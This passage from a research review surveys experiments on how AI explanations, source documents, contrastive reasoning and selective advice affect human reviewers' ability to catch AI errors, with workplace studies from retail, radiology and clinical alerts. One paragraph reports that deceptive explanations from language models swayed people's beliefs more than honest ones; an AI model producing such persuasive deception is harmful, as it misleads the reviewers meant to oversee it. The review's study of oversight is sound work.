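Chen and colleagues present their results partly as a paradox of expertise, because the tutors accepted less advice, right or wrong, than the others did. The tutors had training and perhaps more confidence, but without AI they judged praise no more accurately than the others (69.6% correct, against 71.4%). The experiment is therefore poor evidence about reviewers who know more than the system.

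### Feeling that one understands

An explanation may also change how much people think they understand. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw feature weights for the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the inputs so that the AI was wrong on half the cars.

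On average, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so consulting this AI slightly reduced their accuracy. Those who felt they understood how it worked switched more in both directions. They also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both views were associated with giving up more right answers.

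The responsibility finding matters for oversight because a human reviewer is there partly to answer for the decision, but it is a correlation. People who already trusted the AI may have been more willing to say they understood it. The researchers randomized only the explanation, and its correlations with helpful and harmful switches were 0.04 and 0.11, neither of which would be significant in a sample of 200. Matschak and colleagues write that explanations can lead people to over-rely on AI. That may well be true, but a simple comparison of their two groups doesn't establish it.

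### Explanations with no content, and misleading ones

If explanations persuade people without informing them, an empty (placebic) explanation might work as well as a real one. According to Mishra and colleagues, Eiband and colleagues showed in 2019 that placebic explanations can increase trust in a system.

*The Drawback of Insight* tested the idea with 60 blurred photographs of objects. An AI labelled each one, and about 225 people rated their agreement with the label on a seven-point scale. One group saw only a label, such as "This is a trophy." Another read that it was a trophy because it looked like one. A third read that it had a gold-colored cup and a white square base. (The AI was simulated, so its age doesn't matter here.)

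The researchers took the wrong labels and their reasons from an earlier group of people, who had named the objects in the blurred photographs and described what they saw. A wrong label therefore came with a reason a sincere person might have given, such as that the object was a medal because it was circular, gold and hanging from a ribbon. Such reasons fit right and wrong labels about equally well, so by Bayes' rule they should hardly change anyone's mind.

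The empty and the meaningful reasons had very similar effects. Both reduced agreement among people uncomfortable with technology and among people high in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. For each extra point of neuroticism, the effect of a reason on agreement was 0.15 points lower for empty reasons and 0.13 points lower for meaningful ones. These people seem to have reacted to the presence of an explanation, regardless of its content.

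In the car experiment, GPT-5.1 gave separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, as well as an overall verdict. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the AI was right, but people treated it as if it were. When they could see that the two verdicts agreed, they accepted 80.0% of correct advice instead of 70.8%, and rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice instead of 37.5%. Seeing the two verdicts disagree made almost no difference.

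This mistake is natural because two opinions are normally better than one, but here both came from the same model, which could make the same error twice. A system that lists several consistent reasons for its output could mislead a reviewer in the same way if they all come from one faulty assumption.

Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. Danry and colleagues reported in 2025 that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. Marusich and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that deceptive explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones or no explanation at all. If false claims regularly come with more convincing arguments than true ones, a convincing argument is slight evidence against the claim.

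That result concerns text meant to deceive, but a system that has to justify every output will also give reasons for its wrong ones, even with no intent to deceive. This happened in the experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, and people accepted wrong advice in all of them.

### When explanations lower agreement

Explanations don't always make people agree more, as the experiment with blurred photographs showed. In two other experiments, explanations had mixed effects on how people responded to a system.

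*Humans in XAI* (2024) describes an experiment in which 742 people chose between real-money lotteries with different levels of risk. Before their final choice, an animated character called Floka recommended a level of risk based on their answers to a questionnaire. The table shows how many of the people whose first choice differed from Floka's recommendation then moved towards or past it.

| What Floka added to the recommendation | Moved towards the advice |
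|---|---|
| Three selected reasons | 61.5% |
| A remark about the person's emotional state | 60.6% |
| Every questionnaire answer used, with its effect | 58.1% |
| "Another decision is inappropriate!" | 57.9% |
| Only that it came from a personality profile | 50.7% |

None of the differences in the table was significant at the 5% level, though the difference between giving three selected reasons and giving almost no explanation came close (*p* = 0.07). Among people who took the advice, those given almost no explanation ended up closest to it, at an average of 0.66 steps away, compared with 1.24 for those who saw every answer and its effect. So showing the full calculation may have led slightly more people to move, but made them follow the advice less exactly.

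The fourth row is relevant to reactance theory because Floka's remark was close to an order and gave no reason, yet people who received it were no less likely to follow the advice than those who received the advice almost without comment. The paper uses the word "reactance" differently, for the distance between the advice and the final choices of people who rejected it. Someone who kept a first choice far from the recommendation would score high on this measure even if they felt no pressure. Of the people who saw the full list of answers, only one moved away from the advice.

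The experiment can't show whether following Floka's advice was wise, because there was no correct answer to compare it with. The recommended level of risk came from a simple scoring rule, and a person who disagreed with it may have been right about her own preferences.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied a tool that estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. In their second study, 41 people wrote about a recent emotional experience. Some saw only a meter with the overall estimate, and others also saw each word coloured by its effect on the estimate. Participants then rated the emotion in their own writing and the tool's accuracy.

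When the meter matched people's own view, those who also saw the coloured words rated the tool less accurate, at about 5.6 out of 7 in the researchers' statistical model, against 7.0 for people who saw only the meter. When the meter was three points away from their own view, the ratings were about 3.5 with the coloured words and 1.8 without. The words made a bad estimate seem more reasonable, but they also revealed mistakes behind a good one. For example, one participant who had written "I was not thrilled" saw the tool count "thrilled" as very positive.

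People are usually the best judges of what they meant to express, so a mismatch with their own view was fairly good evidence that the tool had failed. Among people who saw only the meter, a larger mismatch went with a much lower rating of the tool's accuracy (*r* = −0.90). Among those who saw the coloured words, the relationship was weak and not significant (*r* = −0.18). The coloured words accurately showed how the tool worked, but the ratings of people who saw them depended less on whether it had judged their own writing correctly.

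The study was small and measured opinions of the tool rather than acceptance of advice. The tool only added up scores for separate words, while current language models easily handle a phrase like "not thrilled". Mistakes in these models' explanations are likely to be harder to see.

### Difficulty, expertise and mismatch

Task difficulty is one possible reason why an explanation might raise agreement in one experiment and lower it in another, but there is little evidence for it here. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the student task was harder than the income task for both people and GPT-4o, yet the effect of explanations on accuracy did not differ between the two tasks (*p* = 0.75). This is only an indirect test, since the tasks also differed in subject. None of these experiments made the same task easier for some people and harder for others.

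Expertise doesn't explain the difference well either. In the tutoring experiment, written reasoning made both tutors and non-tutors accept more wrong verdicts. In the car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice. This suggests that expertise can help people catch errors, but it doesn't show that expertise changes the effect of an explanation. In the experiment with blurred photographs, the trait that mattered was comfort with technology, which a surgeon may lack despite knowing a great deal about surgery.

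A visible mismatch has the best support, though mainly from Springer and Whittaker's small study. When an explanation shows people something they can recognise as a mistake, it lowers their opinion of an output they would otherwise have accepted. This could help people tell right outputs from wrong ones if visible mistakes were more common behind the wrong ones. Where right outputs also rest on visibly odd reasons, as with the word-colouring tool, people may reject good advice because of its explanation.

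The amount of text may matter too. *Humans in XAI* attributes the weaker results for its full list of answers to information overload. Overload doesn't explain the results for the empty reasons in the blurred-photograph experiment, which added only a few words. Haag suggests instead that an explanation has to fit the mental work a task requires, so the same kind can help in one task and hinder in another. This is plausible and would explain why no kind of explanation did reliably better than the others, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

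### Which explanations improved discernment

| Experiment | Acceptance of right advice | Acceptance of wrong advice | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Rose | Rose | No evidence of a gain |
| Marusich and colleagues | Rose | Rose as much or more | Appears to have fallen |
| Mishra and colleagues, written explanations | Rose by 4.7 points | Rose by 2.3 points, not significant | Rose by 2.4 points, not significant |
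| Chen and colleagues, written reasoning | Rose by about 3 points | Rose by about 6 points | Fell by about 3 points |
| Matschak and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| *The Drawback of Insight* | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Unknown |
| *Humans in XAI* | No correct answer | No correct answer | Unknown |
| Springer and Whittaker | Opinions only | Opinions only | Unknown |

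None of these explanations clearly meets the criterion. The unknown results matter because some researchers' design advice depends on them. *The Drawback of Insight* recommends withholding explanations from people who are anxious or uncomfortable with technology, because they agree with the AI more without them. But a fifth of the AI's labels were wrong. If these people agreed less when shown explanations mostly because they rejected wrong labels, the explanations were helping them, and withholding them would be a mistake.

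Other experiments suggest that explanations can help. According to Mishra and colleagues, a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues found that feature weights led people to follow right advice more often without making them reject wrong advice less often. If both findings are correct, discernment rose. But as in the car experiment, failing to detect more acceptance of wrong advice doesn't show that there was none. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues at a public art festival, in which explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking task.

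Explanations might still improve discernment. In most of these experiments, the explanations argued for the AI's answer or described how the AI reached it, and few experiments gave people new facts about the case. Many were also too small to detect a modest improvement. A 5-point rise in discernment would be useful in a hospital that reviews thousands of alerts a year, but the car experiment, with 3,840 decisions, could not reliably have distinguished a rise of that size from chance.

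## Experiments on other ways to present advice for checking

An explanation that only defends the AI's answer or describes how it arose leaves people to judge the case themselves, which can take as much work as doing the task without the AI. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is why explanations have often failed to reduce over-reliance. On their account, people choose, not always consciously, between accepting the AI's answer and working on the task by weighing the effort against how much they value a correct answer. An explanation should then reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking the answer take much less effort than starting afresh.

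### Checking a route through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer. The other half also saw its route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

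The drawn route reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares. It did not reliably change over-reliance in small and medium mazes. Small mazes are so easy to solve that a drawn route saves almost no effort.

Another 170 people got the explanation in words ("left, up, right, up"), so they had to trace the route themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route drawn, and about as many as people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the route coloured blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

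People also accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when they were paid more for correct ones. In a further experiment, 114 people earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of these mazes, so accepting every answer unchecked would have cost people an average of 12.5 cents a maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one.

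This is good evidence that people check more when checking is easy and the stakes are high, but the drawn route exposed every error only because the researchers designed it to. A language model's argument for a wrong diagnosis may not contain an error as easy to see as a route that crosses a wall.

Fok and his co-author Daniel Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check. They add that the check can confirm the AI's choice of exit but can't rule it out, because if the AI's route goes through a wall, there may still be another way to the same exit. They also expect, but did not test, that a drawn route would be of little use if the question is which of three exits is nearest, because the reviewer would still have to find the other two routes and compare them.

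Real tasks vary in the same way. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from one highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but can't tell from highlighted praise alone whether a film review is favourable, because the critic may turn against the film in the last line.

Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in each of those, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Twenty-one others, including one on sepsis treatment, showed no such gain. The remaining three showed a gain, but people also achieved one with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could see the results when they did.

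They also give an example that shows a limit of discernment as a measure. Two people sort images into 1,000 categories, and alone they are right 80% and 50% of the time. An AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both people see exactly when it is right. Each accepts the AI's right answers and does the rest alone, so both have perfect discernment, but their accuracies are 82% and 55%. The accuracies differ because, in a task with many possible answers, a reviewer who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer herself.

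### Source evidence beside the verdict

For many tasks, the source material is the closest equivalent to a drawn route. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy it took to build. Each verdict came with the AI's certainty as a percentage and two documents that opened on the same screen. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, such as where the documents conflicted, and the third got only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. People had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were right.

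| Shown with the verdict and documents | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discernment | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated verdict | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Discernment was far higher than in the experiments with used cars or tutors' replies, but the documents may have little to do with this, because the tasks were different and participants lost nothing by choosing more research. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully whatever explanation they got. That goes beyond their results, because there was no comparison group without the documents.

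The experiment does show that people will read evidence if it is close at hand. Only three of the 208 people never opened a document, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to outside sources 10% to 28% of the time. People with a written explanation opened fewer documents and did about as well, so the explanations may have saved them some reading, but these people were also relying partly on the AI's own account of the evidence. The researchers did not compare how long the groups took.

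The AI was Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024. Its age matters little for the comparison between groups because the researchers chose claims so that half of its verdicts were wrong. However, a newer model's mistakes might be harder to spot.

An early version of the study asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. In trial sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit. This is a problem for any review scheme that relies on source evidence. Reviewers hardly need the AI's verdict when the documents are short and clearly answer the question, but checking long documents takes about as much work as the original task.

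The researchers left out the sources' names so that participants' existing opinions of the sources wouldn't affect the results. Some participants then treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability, so a misleading document could easily seem reliable to them if it included statistics.

### Comparing the AI's choice with the reviewer's

When an AI recommends A to a reviewer who was about to choose B, she wants to know why A is better than B, and a list of A's merits may not tell her. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that make this comparison. The 628 participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. For example, the AI suggested pilates for a retired woman of 62 who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The usual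 kind of explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

The "many people" choice came from a statistical model of earlier participants' answers. In one variation, the researchers replaced it with a random exercise. In another, people chose first, and the explanation compared the AI's suggestion with their answer. The researchers used their own models to select what to compare and GPT-4, an older language model, to word the explanations. Everyone did 14 tasks, with or without the AI, and then five more alone.

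| Explanation | Correct with AI | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |

People learned more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from the usual explanation (*d* = 0.35), but the contrast didn't help them catch the AI's errors. The published averages imply that people accepted about 73% of correct suggestions, so discernment was roughly 15 points across the four AI groups.

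The experiment's design may have hidden a benefit. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the mistake people were most likely to make anyway, and the contrast with the predicted choice set that suggestion beside another wrong answer. Buçinca and colleagues think this may be why over-reliance didn't fall. In practice, a reviewer will sometimes have the right answer in mind when the AI is wrong, and a contrast might then help her defend it or lead her to abandon it.

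The gain in skill could be valuable, since a reviewer who knows more should catch more errors later. But the final test came straight after the tasks, so it couldn't measure whether the learning lasted. The comparison with the group without AI is also less reliable than the comparisons among the other groups, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% with the AI's help but kept those who scored that low without it.

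People who saw the contrast before choosing rated their autonomy at about 3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.7 for those who got only the reasons for the AI's choice. This gives some support to the idea that a one-sided justification feels more like pressure, though Buçinca and colleagues didn't ask about threat or anger.

### Reasons for and against

A system can also present arguments for both sides. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which a language model explained why a claim might be true and why it might be false, and people accepted fewer of its wrong verdicts. That result alone doesn't show that people got better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, because seeing both sides of every claim could make them doubt right verdicts too.

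Having the model argue both sides should help if the case for the wrong side is usually weaker and reviewers can tell. If the model argues both sides equally well, reviewers read twice as much and learn nothing about which is right. Conflicting output also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will check more closely. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, seeing the model's two partial verdicts disagree made almost no difference to what people accepted.

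Fok and Weld describe evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against several options without recommending any. It should provoke little reactance because people have no recommendation to accept or refuse. For the same reason, it has no acceptance rate, so researchers would have to evaluate it by comparing the accuracy of people's decisions with and without it.

### A first judgment before the advice

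Another approach keeps the explanation the same but has the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested this, along with other ways of making people think before they accept advice, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). These measures, which they call cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation.

According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the measures also made people follow the AI's correct advice less often, so they may not have become much better at telling good advice from bad. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit went mostly to people who enjoy hard thinking. Fok and Weld add that cognitive forcing tends to slow decisions.

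The same idea failed in a later test, the 2025 exercise experiment. People who chose first and then saw the AI's suggestion compared with their own choice accepted 59% of wrong suggestions, against 58% for people who saw the usual explanation before deciding. Those who chose first also felt less competent and less connected to the AI. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed directly at a person's own answer is unusually persuasive, which could have cancelled out the benefit of thinking first. This is plausible, but no group chose first and then got an ordinary explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing first from the effect of the comparison.

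The people who chose first also felt less free than those who saw a contrast before deciding. Telling people that their answer is inferior after they have committed to it might well provoke reactance. But these people accepted as many wrong suggestions as anyone else, so if they resented being corrected, it didn't make them less likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

### Advice on only some decisions

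Every display so far adds something for the reviewer to read, but an AI system could also withhold advice on some cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Every decision had two equally good options and two or three worse ones. People chose, saw a recommendation with reasons written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

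One group got advice on every decision. The other group read beforehand that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. For this group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two decisions, participants in both groups got a recommendation for a good option other than the one they had chosen.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, the acceptance rate for those recommendations was 53.3% after selective advice and 38.2% after constant advice. Among everyone else, it was 68.1% after selective advice and 73.4% after constant advice. The drop in this larger group was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two groups' responses was (*p* = 0.016). People's ratings of their own skill predicted how they responded to selective advice, but their actual performance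 on the earlier decisions did not.

Selective advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases where self-rated experts gave a poor first answer that the advice would have improved. Before the AI first withheld advice, experts in the selective group accepted it 61% of the time and those in the constant group 57%. Afterwards, acceptance rose to 67% in the selective group and fell to 41% in the constant group.

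They attribute this to cognitive burden, the repeated effort of deciding whether to accept a recommendation. Confident people have to weigh each piece of advice against a view they already trust, and they tire of it. People who feel out of their depth want the advice, so withholding it gives them no relief. In line with this, self-rated experts reported less mental effort with selective advice (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), while the others reported the same effort either way.

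However, in the researchers' statistical model, lower burden accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point difference in the experts' acceptance. People also rated the effort at the end, so those who had agreed with the AI more may simply have remembered the task as easier.

The data do not support reactance, the obvious rival explanation. During the first six decisions, the AI disagreed with people in the constant-advice group about three times on average, and with people in the other group about once. If those disagreements had provoked reactance, the experts who faced the most of them should have become the least willing to accept advice. But among experts who got constant advice, the number of disagreements did not predict later acceptance (*p* = 0.95). Acceptance fell from 56.7% to 38.2% for those with three or fewer disagreements, and only to 45.8% for those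 with more.

This counts against reactance, though not decisively. The two subgroups had only 34 and 24 people, and they did not rate how threatened they felt. The number of disagreements was not random either, since the AI disagreed more with people who chose badly, and they had better reason to listen to it. In cases where the AI gave one group no advice, it also urged the other to switch to an alternative even if their first choice was just as good, and an expert might resent one such pointless correction as much as three.

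All of the advice was sound, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance or discernment. Selective advice improved the final answers of self-rated experts more than those of the others (*p* = 0.036), but this was possible only because the experts had become more willing to follow an AI that was always right. With a less accurate system, the same willingness would also lead them to accept more errors.

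A real system also would not withhold advice at random. If it withheld advice when its confidence was low, it would avoid some errors and leave reviewers to decide the hardest cases alone. That may suit an experienced nurse better than a trainee.

### Explanations that people avoid

A simpler way to reduce the load on reviewers is to show explanations only on request. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied who asks for them. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real loans of $10,000. In the main experiment, they chose between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. According to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, about 80% chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could.

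Some of the people who didn't look at the explanations may not have been interested, but the effect of incentives suggests that others avoided them on purpose. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the scores and less likely to look at the explanations, especially after learning that the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people whose pay didn't depend on the outcome. The gap almost vanished when the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

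Participants had something to lose by viewing the explanations, because they more often overrode the AI's most profitable recommendation when the explanations revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. Whether these overrides count as under-reliance depends on whether the right decision is the most profitable one or the fairest, so discernment has no single value here.

A second experiment found a more ordinary reason for passing up explanations, which is that people do not always work out how useful one would be. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the cause. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more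 valuable, because they now knew that the label was misleading if the gap was the cause. Instead they offered 25.6% less. They offered 23.7% more only after someone had guided them through the reasoning.

Hart, the nurse who had noticed the dialysis catheter, was in a similar position. Chan's result suggests that a nurse with that kind of knowledge may think she needs the explanation less, even though it would help her more.

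Explanations shown only on request are therefore most likely to go unread where reading them would make a profitable or convenient decision harder. The fact-checkers in Warren's experiment opened almost all of them, but they stood to gain no bonus and had nothing to feel guilty about. A reviewer whose manager counts how many cases she closes has a motive not to open the explanation. If it is displayed automatically, she no longer chooses whether to open it, although she can still ignore it.

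### Discernment, time and acceptance compared

These experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so readers can't use the table to rank the formats. "None" means the study made no such measurement or comparison.

| Format | Discernment | Time | Acceptance and goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route drawn on a hard maze | None, but over-reliance fell and accuracy rose | None | Trust ratings only |
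| Source documents with the verdict | 37 to 39 points, with no group lacking documents | None | 55% of verdicts used overall |
| Contrast with the likely choice | About 15 points, no clear change | None | People felt freer |
| Reasons for and against | Unknown, but over-reliance fell | Unknown | Unknown |
| Judgment before advice | Unclear, as over-reliance fell in 2021 but not in 2025 | Tends to be slower | People liked it less |
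| Advice on some decisions | None, as all advice was sound | 43 seconds after seeing advice, against 48 | Up 15 points for self-rated experts, down 5 for others |
| Explanation on request | None | Unknown | 45% asked to see it |

The drawn maze route has the best evidence of helping people catch errors, but the maze task is the least like a reviewer's ordinary work. The gaps in the time column are a problem because these formats are supposed to make checking faster. Suppose a nurse has an hour for 60 alerts, and a new display lets her judge each one correctly but takes two minutes per alert to read. She will get through 30 and have to accept or dismiss the other 30 unread.

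## Evidence from workplaces that use algorithmic advice

Unlike most people in experiments, a professional who works with an algorithm every day knows the kind of case she is judging, answers to someone for the result, and may have watched the system make mistakes for months. Studies of such professionals are closer to real oversight but harder to interpret, because companies and hospitals rarely change one thing at a time.

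### Stock allocation at Tapestry

At Tapestry, the New York company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compares two algorithms that advised them. Brown describes both in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. The first was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which allocators could easily follow. The second was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays, and allocators could not see how it reached its figures. Each algorithm was used to advise on half of the decisions.

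Allocators accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often than the simple rule's, and got better results with them. When they overruled the simple rule, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue. DeStefano and colleagues say the two algorithms performed similarly, which would make the allocators' changes the likely cause of the worse results. The pattern appeared where allocators felt very uncertain about demand.

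The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. They call one of their explanations "overconfident troubleshooting", which means rejecting a recommendation because one mistakenly believes one understands the process behind it. Suppose the simple rule weights the last three weeks at 50%, 30% and 20%, and a store sold 10, 4 and 4 handbags, starting with the latest week. The rule forecasts sales of 7 (5 + 1.2 + 0.8). An allocator can see that one good week raised the forecast, decide that a party of tourists must have come in, and send only four. She may be right, but she could find a story like this for almost any number. Brown reports that allocators often constructed such stories, which led them to overrule the rule.

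The other explanation is "social proofing". Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, and this reassured them when they couldn't examine it themselves. According to Brown, the researchers think the effect came from the colleagues' involvement and the model's opacity together.

This makes the experiment a poor test of transparency alone. The simple rule also ignored promotions and holidays, so an allocator who knew about next week's sale had a good reason to override it, and less reason to override a model that had already accounted for the sale. Two algorithms can be equally accurate on average and still fail on different products, and allocators could probably predict the simple one's failures more easily. A cleaner test would use one model throughout, show its workings to half of the allocators, and tell half of each group that colleagues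 had helped build it.

The experiment also provides little evidence about reactance. The interviews describe people who thought they had found a mistake, which is a different complaint from feeling pressured.

### Advice that people can't reconcile with their own view

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes a study of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. They used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess bone age, a measure of how far a child's skeleton has matured. In all three departments, the tools often disagreed with the radiologist's first reading and gave no reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. In two departments, the radiologists did not use the AI's results in their final judgments.

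Radiologists in one of the three departments regularly used their AI tool. They put effort into what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", ways of relating the tool's claims to their own knowledge. An acceptance rate would have shown only that one department used its tool and two didn't. Observation and interviews showed what the radiologists did between seeing a result and signing a report, which gave later researchers something specific to test.

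But an observational study can't establish that interrogating a tool makes people use it. The departments had different tasks and tools, and radiologists may have interrogated the tool that seemed worth the effort. The study also did not measure whether diagnoses improved, so it is unclear whether radiologists in two departments relied on the AI too little or were right to ignore it.

The contrast with Tapestry may come from how much people knew without the AI. A radiologist has the scan in front of her and is trained to read it, while an allocator is guessing what shoppers will buy. An unexplained figure can be enough to help an allocator decide, but it is less useful to a radiologist who has to defend her report and can't say why she changed her mind.

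If people resist algorithmic advice because it comes without reasons, giving reasons should help them reconcile it with their own view. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, tested this at a public employment agency in Europe between October 2019 and June 2020. Counsellors there rate each newly registered person's risk of being out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. At three job centres, they first saw only an algorithm's rating, while at three others they also saw the six personal or local characteristics that had contributed most to it. They could then keep or replace the rating, and they scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5.

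The explanations made counsellors relatively more confident when they listed characteristics that counsellors already treated as strong causes of long unemployment. Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias and consider the extra confidence unwarranted. That conclusion is slightly hasty, because a characteristic may be familiar to counsellors because it does predict long unemployment. If ratings with familiar reasons were right more often, more confidence in them would be justified.

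Their concern is still serious. The list shows which factors influenced the algorithm's output, and counsellors can easily mistake these for the reasons this particular person is still out of work. The researchers randomised only six job centres, so a difference between the centres could in principle look like an effect of the explanations, though the researchers think this is very unlikely.

### Clinical alerts

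Hospitals and clinics have by far the largest record of people rejecting software advice. Prescribing systems warn about allergies, drug interactions and doses, and clinicians can usually dismiss the warnings. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) counted 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of the alerts, and the researchers judged 53% of the overrides to be appropriate.

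In that study, clinicians overrode 77.4% of warnings about patients' allergies and 78.0% of recommendations based on kidney function. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that monitored only override rates would have missed this difference.

These alerts follow fixed rules and normally show the problem, such as an allergy on the patient's record, so they are not unexplained advice. Clinicians still override most alerts of some kinds.

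The usual explanation is alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues (2017) tested two versions of it in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians from 2010 to 2013. The first is that clinicians have too much to sort through, and the second is that they stop noticing an alert they have seen many times.

The evidence favoured the first explanation. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. They also became 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time. The burden seems to come from sorting the alerts. Wolczynski and colleagues proposed something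 similar for self-rated experts who got AI advice on every decision.

Even this result, that people accept fewer repeated alerts, could have causes other than fatigue. A doctor who had a good reason to refuse a reminder in March will probably refuse it again in June, even if she isn't fatigued. She may also resent software that repeats a reminder she has already refused, which would be reactance.

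Ancker's finding that nurse practitioners were four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts is just as ambiguous. Brehm's theory could explain it, because people used to deciding for themselves have more freedom to lose. But physicians may also have been more confident in their own judgment or had different patients.

The override rate doesn't show how well doctors distinguish right alerts from wrong ones. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are right. One doctor reads every chart and accepts exactly those ten, while another accepts ten at random, on average one right and nine wrong. Both have an override rate of 90%, but discernment, the acceptance rate for right alerts minus the rate for wrong ones, is 100 percentage points for the first doctor and zero for the second. The override rate also wouldn't reveal anger, or rules like the one that made Beebe, the oncology nurse, follow a sepsis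 alert she didn't believe.

Chart reviews like Nanji's can identify good judgment, but to detect reactance a hospital would have to run an experiment that varied only the pressure to accept a recommendation.

### Overrides judged by their results

Companies can sometimes measure whether overrides were wise by blocking some of them at random. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer that employed three of the four researchers. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can replace it with a larger one. The managers' prices accounted for about 7% of daily price observations but about 15% of revenue.

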